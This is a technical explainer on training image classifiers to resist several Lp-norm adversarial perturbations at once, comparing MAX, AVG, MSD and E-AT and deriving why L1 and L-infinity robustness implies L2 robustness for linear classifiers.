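# Cheaper training for robustness to several Lp perturbation types at once

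## Robustness in several norms and what it costs to train

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class, such as "frog" or "truck". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those values that makes the network return the wrong class, while a person still sees the same picture. The best-tested defence is adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs the pictures throughout training and the network learns from the perturbed versions.

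Adversarial training works, but the protection is narrow. A network trained to resist faint noise spread over the whole picture usually still fails when an attacker changes a few pixels by a lot. Training on several kinds of perturbation together gives broader protection, but it takes up to three times as much compute as adversarial training on one kind, which already takes around ten times as much as ordinary training. The more efficient methods are designed to reduce that factor of three.

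### Norms, balls and radii

"Small" needs a definition. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of little photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so to the network it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A perturbation is then a list of 3,072 changes, and an Lp norm turns that list into a single size:

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
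- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one value.

The Lp ball of radius eps_p contains every perturbation whose Lp norm is at most eps_p. A threat model is the set of perturbations an attacker may use, here one such ball or several together. The standard CIFAR-10 radii are eps_1 = 12, eps_2 = 0.5 and eps_inf = 8/255, or about 0.031. The denominator is 255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

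The same perturbation can be large in one norm and small in another:

| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | L1 norm | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | Which ball contains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values change by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | L-infinity only |
| 12 values change from 0 to 1 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | L1 only |
| One value changes by 0.1, the other 3,071 by 0.008 | 24.7 | 0.45 | 0.1 | L2 only |

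None of the three balls (L1, L2 and L-infinity) contains another, so a guarantee for one does not by itself cover the others. For ImageNet, a much larger dataset with bigger images, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2022) uses eps_1 = 255, eps_2 = 2 and eps_inf = 4/255. The L1 radius has to grow with image size because the L1 norm adds up the changes over all the values.

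### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training against one Lp ball is a min-max problem. Write f_θ for the network with weights θ, x_i and y_i for the i-th training picture and its label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is bad. The problem is

    min over θ of   Σ_i   max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ eps_p of   L( f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i )

The inner maximum is the attacker's job and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice people approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats three operations:

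1. Run the network forwards and backwards to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
2. Change the picture in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a step of fixed size.
3. If the result lies outside the ball, move it to the nearest point inside.

The direction that increases the loss fastest depends on the norm. For L-infinity, the step changes every input value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. For L2, it follows the gradient itself. For L1, it changes only the value with the largest gradient, which is very slow when the input has 3,072 values. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, therefore built an L1 attack called SLIDE that spreads each step over many of the values with the largest gradients.

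Once the attack has found a perturbation, the trainer treats it as fixed and updates the weights on the perturbed image. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the inner maximum is exact. Although the procedure seems to work with PGD, the theorem does not strictly apply because PGD only approximates the maximum, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

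Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch of images. A ten-step attack, the length Croce and Hein used on CIFAR-10, adds ten of each, for a total of eleven forward and eleven backward passes.

### Measuring robustness

Researchers measure robustness by attacking the test images and counting how many the network still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound on robustness, because an attack may be too weak to find a harmful perturbation that exists inside the ball.

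Weak attacks were a widespread problem. Plain PGD uses a fixed step size that the user must choose, and a bad choice makes a defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replaced it with APGD, which sets the step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the perturbation radius. At fixed checkpoints, APGD halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass.

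AutoAttack, now the standard evaluation suite, combines two versions of APGD that maximise different losses with FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models.

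L1 needed separate treatment. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker can use only the part of the L1 ball that keeps the image in this range. Earlier L1 attacks moved the perturbation into the ball first and then clipped the pixel values. If a pixel has a value of 0.9 and the first step leaves it an increase of 0.5, clipping cuts that increase to 0.1. The attack could have used the lost 0.4, out of a total budget of 12, on other pixels. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed how to satisfy both constraints together in essentially the same time, used this to build an L1 version of APGD, and found that earlier work had overestimated L1 robustness.

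The better attack also improves training. A network that Maini and colleagues trained on L1 attacks alone kept 7.9% accuracy under L1 attacks at radius 12. A network of the same design that Croce and Hein trained with L1-APGD kept 59.5%.

With three threat models there are three robust accuracies, and it's tempting to average them. The average can hide a complete failure in one norm, and an attacker who is free to choose will choose that norm. Union accuracy is the stricter measure. An image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in all the threat models:

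    union accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i  min over p in {1, 2, inf} of  c_p(i)

Here n is the number of test images, and c_p(i) is 1 if image i survives every attack in the Lp ball and 0 otherwise. The minimum can't be larger than any of its three terms, so union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy in any single norm, and it can be much lower. If five of ten images survive the L1 attacks and five survive the L-infinity attacks, union accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

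Tramèr and Boneh found that most images were robust either to all the perturbation types or to none of them. Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every type, therefore tends to be just below the lowest accuracy against any single type, and improving it requires improving robustness to that type.

### Training in one norm fails on the union

In their 2022 comparison, Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on CIFAR-10 against one norm at a time. The network trained on L-infinity kept 48.1% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but only 6.3% under L1 attacks, so its union accuracy was also 6.3%. Training on L2 gave a union accuracy of 20.9%. Training on L1 gave 22.1%, limited by low accuracy under L-infinity attacks. The L1-trained network's mean accuracy over the three norms was 48.8%, which hides this weakness.

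Larger networks trained against L-infinity attacks are also vulnerable to L1 attacks. One of the strongest L-infinity models then available, a far larger network trained with extra data, reached 65.6% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 8.1% under L1. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity attacks reached 29.8% under L-infinity and 0.0% under L1. The failures occur mostly when a model trained for L1 faces L-infinity attacks, or the reverse. All three ResNet-18 models did reasonably well under L2 attacks, which suggests that L2 training may be unnecessary.

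To show why robustness to L1 and L-infinity perturbations can conflict, Tramèr and Boneh constructed an artificial task in which the conflict is total. The task is to guess a label of +1 or −1 from one strong feature, which equals the label most of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature is random noise with a small shift η towards the label, where η shrinks as 1/√d.

A classifier that reads only the strong feature withstands any L-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, but an L1 perturbation of size 1 can defeat it by changing only that feature. If the classifier instead sums the weak features, an L1 attacker needs a perturbation whose size grows like √d. However, an L-infinity attacker can then reverse the sign of the expected sum by shifting every feature by 2η, which is tiny when d is large. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier has an error rate of at least one half when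 averaged over L-infinity perturbations of radius 2η and L1 perturbations of radius 2, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

Photographs do not follow such simple distributions, and Tramèr and Boneh say that results on these distributions need not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. In their experiments, robustness to several perturbation types was achievable, but it usually added 5 to 10 points of error compared with training on each type separately.

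### MAX, AVG and MSD

The obvious remedy is to include all three Lp balls in the inner maximization. Three ways of doing this have become the baselines that methods that use less compute have to match.

**MAX**, from Tramèr and Boneh, runs a full attack in each norm and trains on whichever result has the highest loss:

    max over p in {1, 2, inf} of   max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ eps_p of   L( f_θ(x + δ), y )

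Training against three norms with ten-step attacks takes 30 forward and 30 backward passes to build the perturbations, plus one of each for the weight update. The total is 31 pairs of passes, about 2.8 times the 11 that single-norm training needs.

**AVG**, also theirs, runs the same three attacks and trains on all the results, so that no computed attack goes to waste:

    Σ over p in {1, 2, inf} of   max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ eps_p of   L( f_θ(x + δ), y )

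The weight update now covers three perturbed copies of each picture, which brings the count to 33 pairs, exactly three times 11.

**MSD**, short for multi steepest descent, comes from Maini and colleagues. Their complaint about MAX and AVG was that each attack is blind to the room the other two balls offer. MSD builds a single perturbation and reconsiders the norm at every step:

    δ_p  =  Proj_p( δ + v_p(δ) )    for each p in {1, 2, inf}
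    new δ  =  whichever δ_p gives the highest loss

Here v_p is the steepest-ascent step for the Lp norm, and Proj_p projects the result back into the Lp ball. All three candidates use the same gradient, so each step needs only one backward pass, plus three forward passes to compare them. If a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass, a ten-step attack and the weight update take about 42 passes, a little under twice the 22 needed for single-norm training.

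The measured times agree fairly well with these counts. The figures below are Croce and Hein's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the standard radii, averaged over three runs. Accuracies are percentages, and an epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 151 | 1.0 |
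| L2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 | 153 | 1.0 |
| L1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 | 195 | 1.3 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 466 | 3.1 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 479 | 3.2 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 306 | 2.0 |

All three baselines have roughly twice the union accuracy of the best single-norm model. MAX and MSD have the same union accuracy, but MSD takes a third less time to train. Compared with them, AVG is about four points lower on union accuracy and about four points higher on clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images classified correctly. According to *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024), this difference arises because averaging puts no special weight on the worst case, while training only on worst cases moves the training images further from clean ones.

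For a network this small, the extra training time is only a nuisance. Over the 80 epochs of Croce and Hein's schedule, single-norm training takes about 3.4 hours on one graphics card and MAX takes about 10.4. At larger scale, the extra time starts to limit what people can attempt. On ImageNet, an epoch took them around 6 hours with a five-step L-infinity or L2 attack and 20 hours with a fifteen-step L1 attack. Running all three attacks on every picture, as MAX does, would need about 32 hours per epoch.

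Seconds per epoch also don't include the time spent on tuning. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Maini and colleagues tried many training settings for each method. MAX passed 40% robust accuracy in only a tenth of its runs, while MSD passed 50% in about 40% of its runs. A method that works at only a few settings may need several full training runs to produce a usable model.

### Why figures from different papers don't line up

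Maini and colleagues originally reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD on CIFAR-10, using a broad set of attacks, with and without gradients, most of them restarted ten times. When Croce and Hein attacked the same network with APGD, union accuracy fell to 41.4%. Accuracy fell from 53.0% to 46.5% under L1 attacks and from 48.0% to 43.1% under L-infinity attacks, but hardly changed under L2 attacks. A little of the L-infinity drop may come from the radius, which was 0.03 in the original evaluation and 8/255 in the later one. The L1 radius was 12 both times, so the stronger attack probably explains the L1 drop.

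Croce and Hein then retrained MSD with their own code and got 43.9%, the third figure for the same method on the same network design. Rankings can also reverse. Maini and colleagues found AVG ahead of MAX, 40.6% to 34.9%, but MAX leads by almost four points in the table above.

The choice of radii can matter more than the choice of method. Tramèr and Boneh's best CIFAR-10 model reached 61.1%, far higher than anything in the table, but they used an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 2000/255 (about 7.8), and left L2 out of the union. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Jiang and Singh's method at two sets of radii, both with eps_1 = 12. With eps_inf = 2/255 and eps_2 = 0.5, union accuracy is 59.1% and L1 is the weakest norm. With eps_inf = 8/255 and eps_2 = 1.5, union accuracy is 37.1% and L2 is the weakest norm.

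Papers also differ in which norms they cover. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) addresses robustness across norms by training on L-infinity and L2, but omits L1, the norm in which L-infinity models do worst. Accuracy also depends heavily on the dataset. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) evaluates models on all three norms and reports a union accuracy of 15.21% for the MSD baseline on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes.

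A gap of one or two percentage points between methods can be meaningful only if the same group trained and attacked both models in the same way. Even then, it may be due to variation between runs. In Croce and Hein's table, the union accuracies of MAX and MSD had standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.8 points across runs of the same method.

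## Why robustness to L1 and L-infinity implies robustness to L2 for a linear classifier

MAX, AVG and MSD all spend part of their training time on L2 attacks. For a linear classifier at the standard CIFAR-10 radii, those attacks would add no robustness. If no perturbation in the L1 ball or the L-infinity ball can change the classifier's prediction on an image, no L2 perturbation of size 0.5 can change it either. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, derived the geometry behind this and calculated the exact L2 radius within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change.

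A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a score, and picks one of two classes by the score's sign. Here w is the list of weights and m is the score on a given image, with signs chosen so that m is positive when the answer is right. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change to its input value. To change the answer, the attacker has to lower the score by at least m. With ten classes, the same reasoning applies to the correct class against each of the other nine, with w as the difference between the two classes' weights.

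### The largest L2 ball inside the union

If a classifier, linear or not, is robust on both the L1 ball and the L-infinity ball, an L2 perturbation can fool it only if it lies outside both balls. Such a perturbation must change at least one input value by more than eps_inf, and its absolute changes must add up to more than eps_1.

The smallest L2 norm that meets both conditions comes from changing one value by eps_inf and spreading the remaining eps_1 − eps_inf evenly over all the others, because even spreading gives the smallest L2 norm for a given sum. With d input values, the largest L2 ball that fits inside the union therefore has radius

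    r_union = sqrt( eps_inf² + (eps_1 − eps_inf)² / (d − 1) )

The formula holds when eps_1 lies between eps_inf and d × eps_inf, which is the case where neither ball contains the other.

For CIFAR-10, this perturbation changes one value by 0.0314 and each of the other 3,071 by 0.0039. Its L2 norm is 0.2182. Croce and Hein's 2022 paper gives 0.2188 because it simplifies the formula by replacing eps_1 − eps_inf with eps_1. Both figures are less than half of the required 0.5.

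Robustness on the L-infinity ball adds little to this result. The L2 norm of any perturbation is at least its L1 norm divided by √d, so robustness on the L1 ball alone guarantees robustness within an L2 radius of 12/√3072, or about 0.2165. This radius shrinks as images get larger, since d is in the denominator.

### The convex hull

The convex hull of the L1 and L-infinity balls consists of every point on a line segment between a point in one ball and a point in the other. A perturbation is in the hull if it can be split into an L1 part and an L-infinity part such that the percentage of the L1 budget used by the first plus the percentage of the L-infinity budget used by the second is at most 100%.

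The earlier example of a perturbation outside both the L1 and L-infinity balls changes one CIFAR-10 value by 0.1 and the other 3,071 by 0.008. Changing every value by 0.008 uses 25.5% of the L-infinity budget, and the extra 0.092 on the one value uses 0.8% of the L1 budget. The total is about 26%, far below 100%, so the perturbation is well inside the hull.

A linear classifier that is safe on both balls is safe on the whole hull. Suppose δ mixes a perturbation r_1 from the L1 ball with a perturbation r_inf from the L-infinity ball, in proportions β and 1 − β. Then

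    w·δ  =  β (w·r_1)  +  (1 − β) (w·r_inf)

The change in score is a weighted average of the two separate changes, so it can't be worse than the worse of the two. Tramèr and Boneh used this argument to prove that an attacker who can mix two Lp perturbation types does no better against a linear classifier than one who must choose between them. Geometrically, the boundary between the two classes is flat, so if both balls lie on one side of it, everything between them does too.

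A two-dimensional example shows the difference between the union and the hull. With eps_inf = 2 and eps_1 = 3, the L-infinity ball is a square with corners at (±2, ±2), and the L1 ball is a diamond with tips at (±3, 0) and (0, ±3).

- **Union.** The right-hand side of the square meets the edge of the diamond at (2, 1). This is the bottom of a dent in the outline, and its distance from the centre is √(2² + 1²) = 2.24. A larger circle would poke out through the dent.
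- **Hull.** A straight edge from the diamond's tip at (3, 0) to the square's corner at (2, 2) closes the dent. The edge lies on the line 2x + y = 6, whose nearest point to the centre is (2.4, 1.2), at a distance of 6/√5 = 2.68.

The largest circle that fits inside the hull therefore has a radius of 2.68, compared with 2.24 for the union. The point (2.4, 1.2) is outside both the square and the diamond, but a linear classifier that is correct everywhere in both shapes is also correct at every point closer to the centre than this one.

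### A short proof

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation in each ball has a simple form:

- **L1:** put the whole budget on the input value with the largest weight. The score falls by eps_1 × max|w_i|.
- **L-infinity:** change every value by eps_inf, each in the harmful direction. The score falls by eps_inf × Σ|w_i|.
- **L2:** change the values in proportion to their weights. The score falls by eps_2 × √(Σ w_i²).

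These are three cases of Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products. Verification methods for deep networks also use it, including the one in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026).

Now suppose the classifier is safe on the first two balls, so that both falls are smaller than the score m. Then

    max|w_i|  <  m / eps_1        and        Σ|w_i|  <  m / eps_inf

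Each squared weight is at most the largest weight times the weight itself, ignoring signs. Adding up over all the weights gives

    Σ w_i²  ≤  max|w_i| × Σ|w_i|  <  m² / (eps_1 × eps_inf)

Taking the square root and multiplying by eps_2 shows that an L2 attack lowers the score by less than m × eps_2 / √(eps_1 × eps_inf). This is less than m, and so too little to change the answer, whenever

    eps_2  ≤  √(eps_1 × eps_inf)

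The argument applies to each image separately. So for a linear classifier at radii that satisfy this condition, adding L2 attacks to an evaluation that already covers the L1 and L-infinity balls exactly would not lower union accuracy.

### The exact theorem

The short proof gives a slight underestimate. The exact radius of the largest L2 ball inside the hull, the hull radius, is

    r_hull = eps_1 / sqrt( eps_1/eps_inf − α + α² )

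where α is the fractional part of eps_1/eps_inf. The same condition on the radii applies as for the union.

The correction exists because the number of non-zero weights must be whole. The inequality in the short proof becomes an equality only if all the non-zero weights have the same size. To put the classifier at the limit of both its L1 and its L-infinity safety, there would have to be exactly eps_1/eps_inf such weights. For CIFAR-10 this ratio is 382.5, which is not a whole number, so the worst case is 382 weights of full size and one of half size. The half-size weight adds 0.25 to the sum of squares instead of the 0.5 in the short proof, so 382.25 replaces 382.5 under the square root. Croce and Hein reach the same weights through a longer argument that works out which flat surfaces can form a face of the hull.

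The correction is noticeable in the two-dimensional example, where the ratio is 1.5 and α is 0.5, but negligible with hundreds of weights. In the example, the simple formula gives √6 ≈ 2.45, while the exact one gives 2.68, which matches the geometry. For a classifier with weights (2, 1) and a score of 6, the worst L1 and L-infinity perturbations each lower the score to exactly 0, as does the worst L2 perturbation of size 2.68.

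The theorem also covers the other norms between L1 and L-infinity. For a general Lp norm, α^q replaces α² and a q-th root replaces the square root, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The radius is then close to eps_1^(1/p) × eps_inf^(1/q), which moves from eps_1 to eps_inf as p goes from 1 to infinity.

Unlike r_union, the hull radius does not depend on the number of input values, d, so the hull's advantage over the union can grow with image size. This advantage is greatest when eps_1/eps_inf is about √d. The L2 ball inside the hull then has about 3.8 times the radius of the one inside the union for MNIST (784 input values), and about 5.3 times for CIFAR-10 (3,072).

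### The hull radius for common test settings

The table applies the formulas to the radii that Croce and Hein used in 2022. The ImageNet row assumes images of 224 × 224 pixels, and the image size affects only r_union.

| Dataset | eps_1 | eps_inf | eps_2 used in tests | r_union | √(eps_1 × eps_inf) | r_hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.218 | 0.6136 | 0.6138 |
| ImageNet | 255 | 4/255 | 2 | 0.657 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
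| MNIST | 10 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.458 | 1.732 | 1.738 |

For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein's 2022 paper gives a hull radius of 0.6178. Putting 12 and 8/255 into the formula gives 0.6138, so the printed figure probably has one wrong digit. The difference doesn't matter here, because both numbers are well above 0.5.

On ImageNet, the hull radius is almost exactly equal to the L2 radius used in the tests, so a slightly smaller eps_1 or eps_inf would break the guarantee. On MNIST, the hull radius is smaller than the tested L2 radius of 2, so even a linear classifier that is safe on both the L1 and L-infinity balls could fail against L2 attacks of that size. The theorem therefore does not justify leaving L2 attacks out of training at the MNIST radii.

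### What the theorem does not prove

The result is weaker for images, even with a linear classifier, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The proof requires the classifier to withstand every perturbation in the L1 ball, including one that changes a single value by 12, which is impossible in an image. A classifier that withstands only the perturbations possible in real images meets a weaker condition than the proof requires.

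A contrived example shows that this can matter. Suppose one input value has a weight of 80 but can move only 0.3 in the harmful direction before reaching its limit. Another 1,700 values each have a weight of 0.5 and plenty of room to move. The rest have a weight of 0, and the score is 30.

- The worst allowed L1 perturbation of size 12 moves the heavy value by 0.3 and spends the other 11.7 on the light ones. The score falls by 29.9.
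- The worst L-infinity perturbation of size 8/255 lowers the score by 29.2.
- An L2 perturbation of size 0.5 can move the heavy value by 0.3 and still has 0.4 to spread over the light ones, since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². The score falls by 32.2, and the answer changes.

Deep networks raise a more basic problem because their class boundaries can bend. In the two-dimensional example, a network could classify every point in the square and the diamond correctly but misclassify a small patch around (2.1, 1.1). That point is outside both shapes but only 2.37 from the centre, within the hull radius of 2.68. For a classifier with curved or jagged boundaries, robustness on the two balls guarantees an L2 radius of only r_union.

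Tramèr and Boneh proved that a non-linear classifier can be robust to both balls without being robust to their convex hull. They used their artificial task with one strong feature and d weak ones again, this time with an L1 radius of 3 and an L-infinity radius of 3/√d, and built a non-linear classifier with an error rate of at most 35% against an attacker who must choose one of the two balls. An attacker who mixes them can use a third of the L1 budget to erase the strong feature and two thirds of the L-infinity budget to erase the average signal in the weak ones. This leaves nothing to distinguish the classes, so every classifier has an error rate of at least 50%.

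This counterexample concerns the hull as a whole, and the mixed perturbation lies far outside the L2 ball within it. The perturbation's L2 norm can reach √5, or about 2.24, while the hull radius for d = 200 is about 0.8. The counterexample therefore leaves open whether networks that withstand L1 and L-infinity attacks also withstand L2 attacks up to the hull radius.

There is some reason to hope that the result extends to deep networks. Many use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear: it divides the space of possible images into a huge number of regions and acts as a linear classifier within each. If one region contained both the L1 and L-infinity balls around an image, the theorem would apply there exactly. In practice the balls may cross many regions, each with its own weights. The ResNet-18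 networks in Croce and Hein's 2022 comparison use softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, so they are not piecewise linear. Croce and Hein therefore conjecture that the L2 result holds approximately for deep networks, and only measurements can test that conjecture.

### Certified training based on the hull

Croce and Hein (2019) used the theorem to train small ReLU networks that are provably robust. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the threat model changes the network's answer, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that have one.

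The method starts from the region around an image where the network is linear. Each hidden ReLU unit's input changes sign across a flat surface, and these surfaces enclose the region. The network's class boundaries are also flat within it. The distance from the image to any of these surfaces is easy to calculate in any norm. Let ρ_1 be the L1 distance to the nearest surface of either kind and ρ_inf the L-infinity distance. No surface cuts through the L1 ball of radius ρ_1 or the L-infinity ball of radius ρ_inf, so none cuts through their convex hull. If the network classifies the image correctly, it is therefore safe against L2 perturbations up to about √(ρ_1 × ρ_inf). These distances ignore pixel limits, so the problem with those limits does not arise.

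Training then has to push the surfaces away. The method, MMR-Universal, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for every surface that is too close:

    λ_1 × max(0, 1 − d_1/γ_1)  +  λ_inf × max(0, 1 − d_inf/γ_inf)

Here d_1 and d_inf are the L1 and L-infinity distances from the training image to the surface, γ_1 and γ_inf are the target distances, and λ_1 and λ_inf set the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to the class boundaries and the nearest region surfaces. The number of region surfaces it includes falls during training from 20% to 5% of the number of hidden units. The penalty has no L2 term, and training uses no attacks.

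Croce and Hein tested the method on CIFAR-10 with eps_1 = 2, eps_2 = 0.1 and eps_inf = 2/255. They kept eps_2 and eps_inf in line with earlier work and chose eps_1 so that the hull radius, 0.125, would slightly exceed eps_2. Separate verification methods certified 35.4% of the first 1,000 test images against all three norms, and attacks failed on 36.2%, so the true union accuracy is between the two. None of the ten other training methods they compared exceeded 2% certified union accuracy.

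The guarantee lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. MMR-Universal classified 53.0% of them correctly, compared with 64.6% for a network trained with MAX. The MAX network also withstood the attacks on more images (42.9%), but the verifiers could not certify any of them. On MNIST, with radii of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, MMR-Universal's certified union accuracy was 79.2%.

The method works only at a small scale, so it has not displaced adversarial training. The network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and one hidden layer of 100 units. The CIFAR-10 radii are between a sixth and a quarter of the standard ones. Croce and Hein themselves described the approach in 2022 as limited to small networks and fairly small radii.

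Later work has extended certified training, but L1 remains difficult. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) present their method, CURE, as the first of its kind, although MMR-Universal came five years earlier. With a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, CURE reached a certified union accuracy of 29.3% at the standard L2 and L-infinity radii, but at an L1 radius of 1, a twelfth of the standard value. According to Jiang and colleagues, L1 certification still gives looser bounds, takes more computation and has less mature software. At their radii the hull radius is 0.18, far below the L2 radius of 0.5, so the theorem would not justify leaving out L2. CURE instead trains on L2 and L-infinity and leaves out L1.

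## Does the L2 result hold for deep networks?

The convex-hull theorem guarantees L2 robustness only for linear classifiers. To test whether the result also holds for deep networks, Croce and Hein trained networks without L2 attacks and then measured their robustness to L2 attacks. Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses either L1 or L-infinity attacks on each batch of training images.

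At the standard radii, networks trained without L2 attacks did almost as well under those attacks as networks trained on them. But leaving out L2 attacks lowered accuracy on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 when the L2 radius was three times the standard one.

### L2 accuracy without L2 training

In the most direct test, Croce and Hein trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FAB, the AutoAttack attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction. They used the sizes of these perturbations to plot the share of images that each network still classifies correctly at each L2 radius. E-AT's curve was close to those of networks trained on L2 attacks, including one trained only on them.

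The table gives the accuracies at radius 0.5. The last column is L2 accuracy divided by clean accuracy, because a network can't withstand an attack on an image it already misclassifies.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 accuracy | Share of correct answers kept under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0 | 59.7 | 71% |
| L1 only | 85.9 | 64.9 | 76% |
| L2 only | 88.9 | 68.7 | 77% |
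| MAX | 80.4 | 66.0 | 82% |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 66.4 | 81% |

E-AT's L2 accuracy is 2.3 points below the L2-trained network's, but its clean accuracy is 7 points lower, which more than explains the difference.

The L1-only row weakens this evidence for the theorem. Even for a linear classifier, robustness on the L1 ball alone guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.22. Yet the network trained only on L1 attacks came within four points of the L2-trained network at radius 0.5. Perhaps any network with some adversarial training can easily withstand an L2 attack of this size.

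ImageNet is a harder test because the L2 radius of 2 almost equals the hull radius. Croce and Hein took three networks that others had trained against L-infinity attacks and trained each for one more epoch, using L1 attacks, E-AT or L2 attacks. DeiT-S and XCiT-S are vision transformers, unlike the ResNets. The figures are accuracies under L2 attacks.

| Network | Before | After L1 attacks | After E-AT | After L2 attacks |
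|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.7 | 37.6 | 41.1 | 41.5 |
| DeiT-S | 40.1 | 42.9 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| XCiT-S | 45.3 | 47.1 | 51.3 | 51.4 |

E-AT came within half a point of L2 training on all three networks and beat L1 training by three to four points. Combining L1 and L-infinity clearly works better here than L1 alone, as the theorem suggests.

### How often MAX and MSD choose L2

MAX and MSD can use L2 whenever it raises the loss most, so their choices show whether L2 attacks add anything during training. For a linear classifier, the answer follows from the worst-case falls in the score. Call these F_1, F_2 and F_inf for the three norms. The inequality behind the hull radius gives

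    F_2  ≤  eps_2 / √(eps_1 × eps_inf)  ×  √(F_1 × F_inf)

At the standard radii, the first factor is 0.5/0.61, or about 0.81. The second is the geometric mean of the other two falls, which can't exceed the larger of them. So if we ignore pixel limits, the L2 attack is always weaker than at least one of the others, and MAX would never select it.

Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 and counted how often MAX and MSD chose each norm in each epoch. For MAX, they counted the norm that gave the highest loss on each image, and for MSD, the norm used at each attack step. Both methods chose L-infinity most often, L1 a quarter to a third as often, and L2 almost never.

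MAX therefore uses a third of its attack steps on L2 perturbations and discards nearly all of them. Because L2 perturbations were so rarely selected, MAX and MSD hardly trained on them, and their L2 accuracies of about 66% are further examples of L2 robustness with little or no L2 training. A badly tuned L2 attack would also produce perturbations that are rarely selected. But L2 accuracy was still about 20 points higher than L-infinity accuracy under the stronger APGD attack used in the final evaluation, so a weak attack is unlikely to be the main reason.

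### Changing the L1 and L-infinity radii

If deep networks were robust only inside the union of the two balls, their L2 robustness would depend on the union radius, which is 0.22 at the standard settings. Croce and Hein tested this by varying the union radius while keeping the hull radius fixed. They started from an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 and ran three epochs of E-AT at several pairs of radii. The pairs ranged from eps_inf = 16/255 and eps_1 = 6, with a union radius of about 0.13, to eps_inf = 4/255 and eps_1 = 24, with a union radius of about 0.44.

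The L2 curves were similar for all the pairs, even though the union radius varied more than threefold. Croce and Hein attribute the small drops to lower clean accuracy. The similarity is good evidence that the union radius does not limit L2 robustness, but weaker evidence that the hull radius sets it, because the hull radius never changed. All the networks also started from the same model, which already had 59.8% accuracy under L2 attacks, and three epochs may not have been enough to separate them.

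Results from Jiang and Singh help fill this gap. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch with E-AT at many radii and tested them all at eps_2 = 0.5. The hull radii and the last column are calculated from their settings and results.

| eps_inf | eps_1 | Hull radius | Clean accuracy | L2 accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 12 | 0.31 | 87.2 | 64.1 | 74% |
| 4/255 | 12 | 0.43 | 86.8 | 66.4 | 76% |
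| 8/255 | 6 | 0.43 | 85.5 | 67.9 | 79% |
| 8/255 | 9 | 0.53 | 84.6 | 67.7 | 80% |
| 8/255 | 15 | 0.69 | 81.9 | 66.9 | 82% |
| 8/255 | 18 | 0.75 | 81.0 | 65.8 | 81% |
| 12/255 | 12 | 0.75 | 77.5 | 64.0 | 83% |
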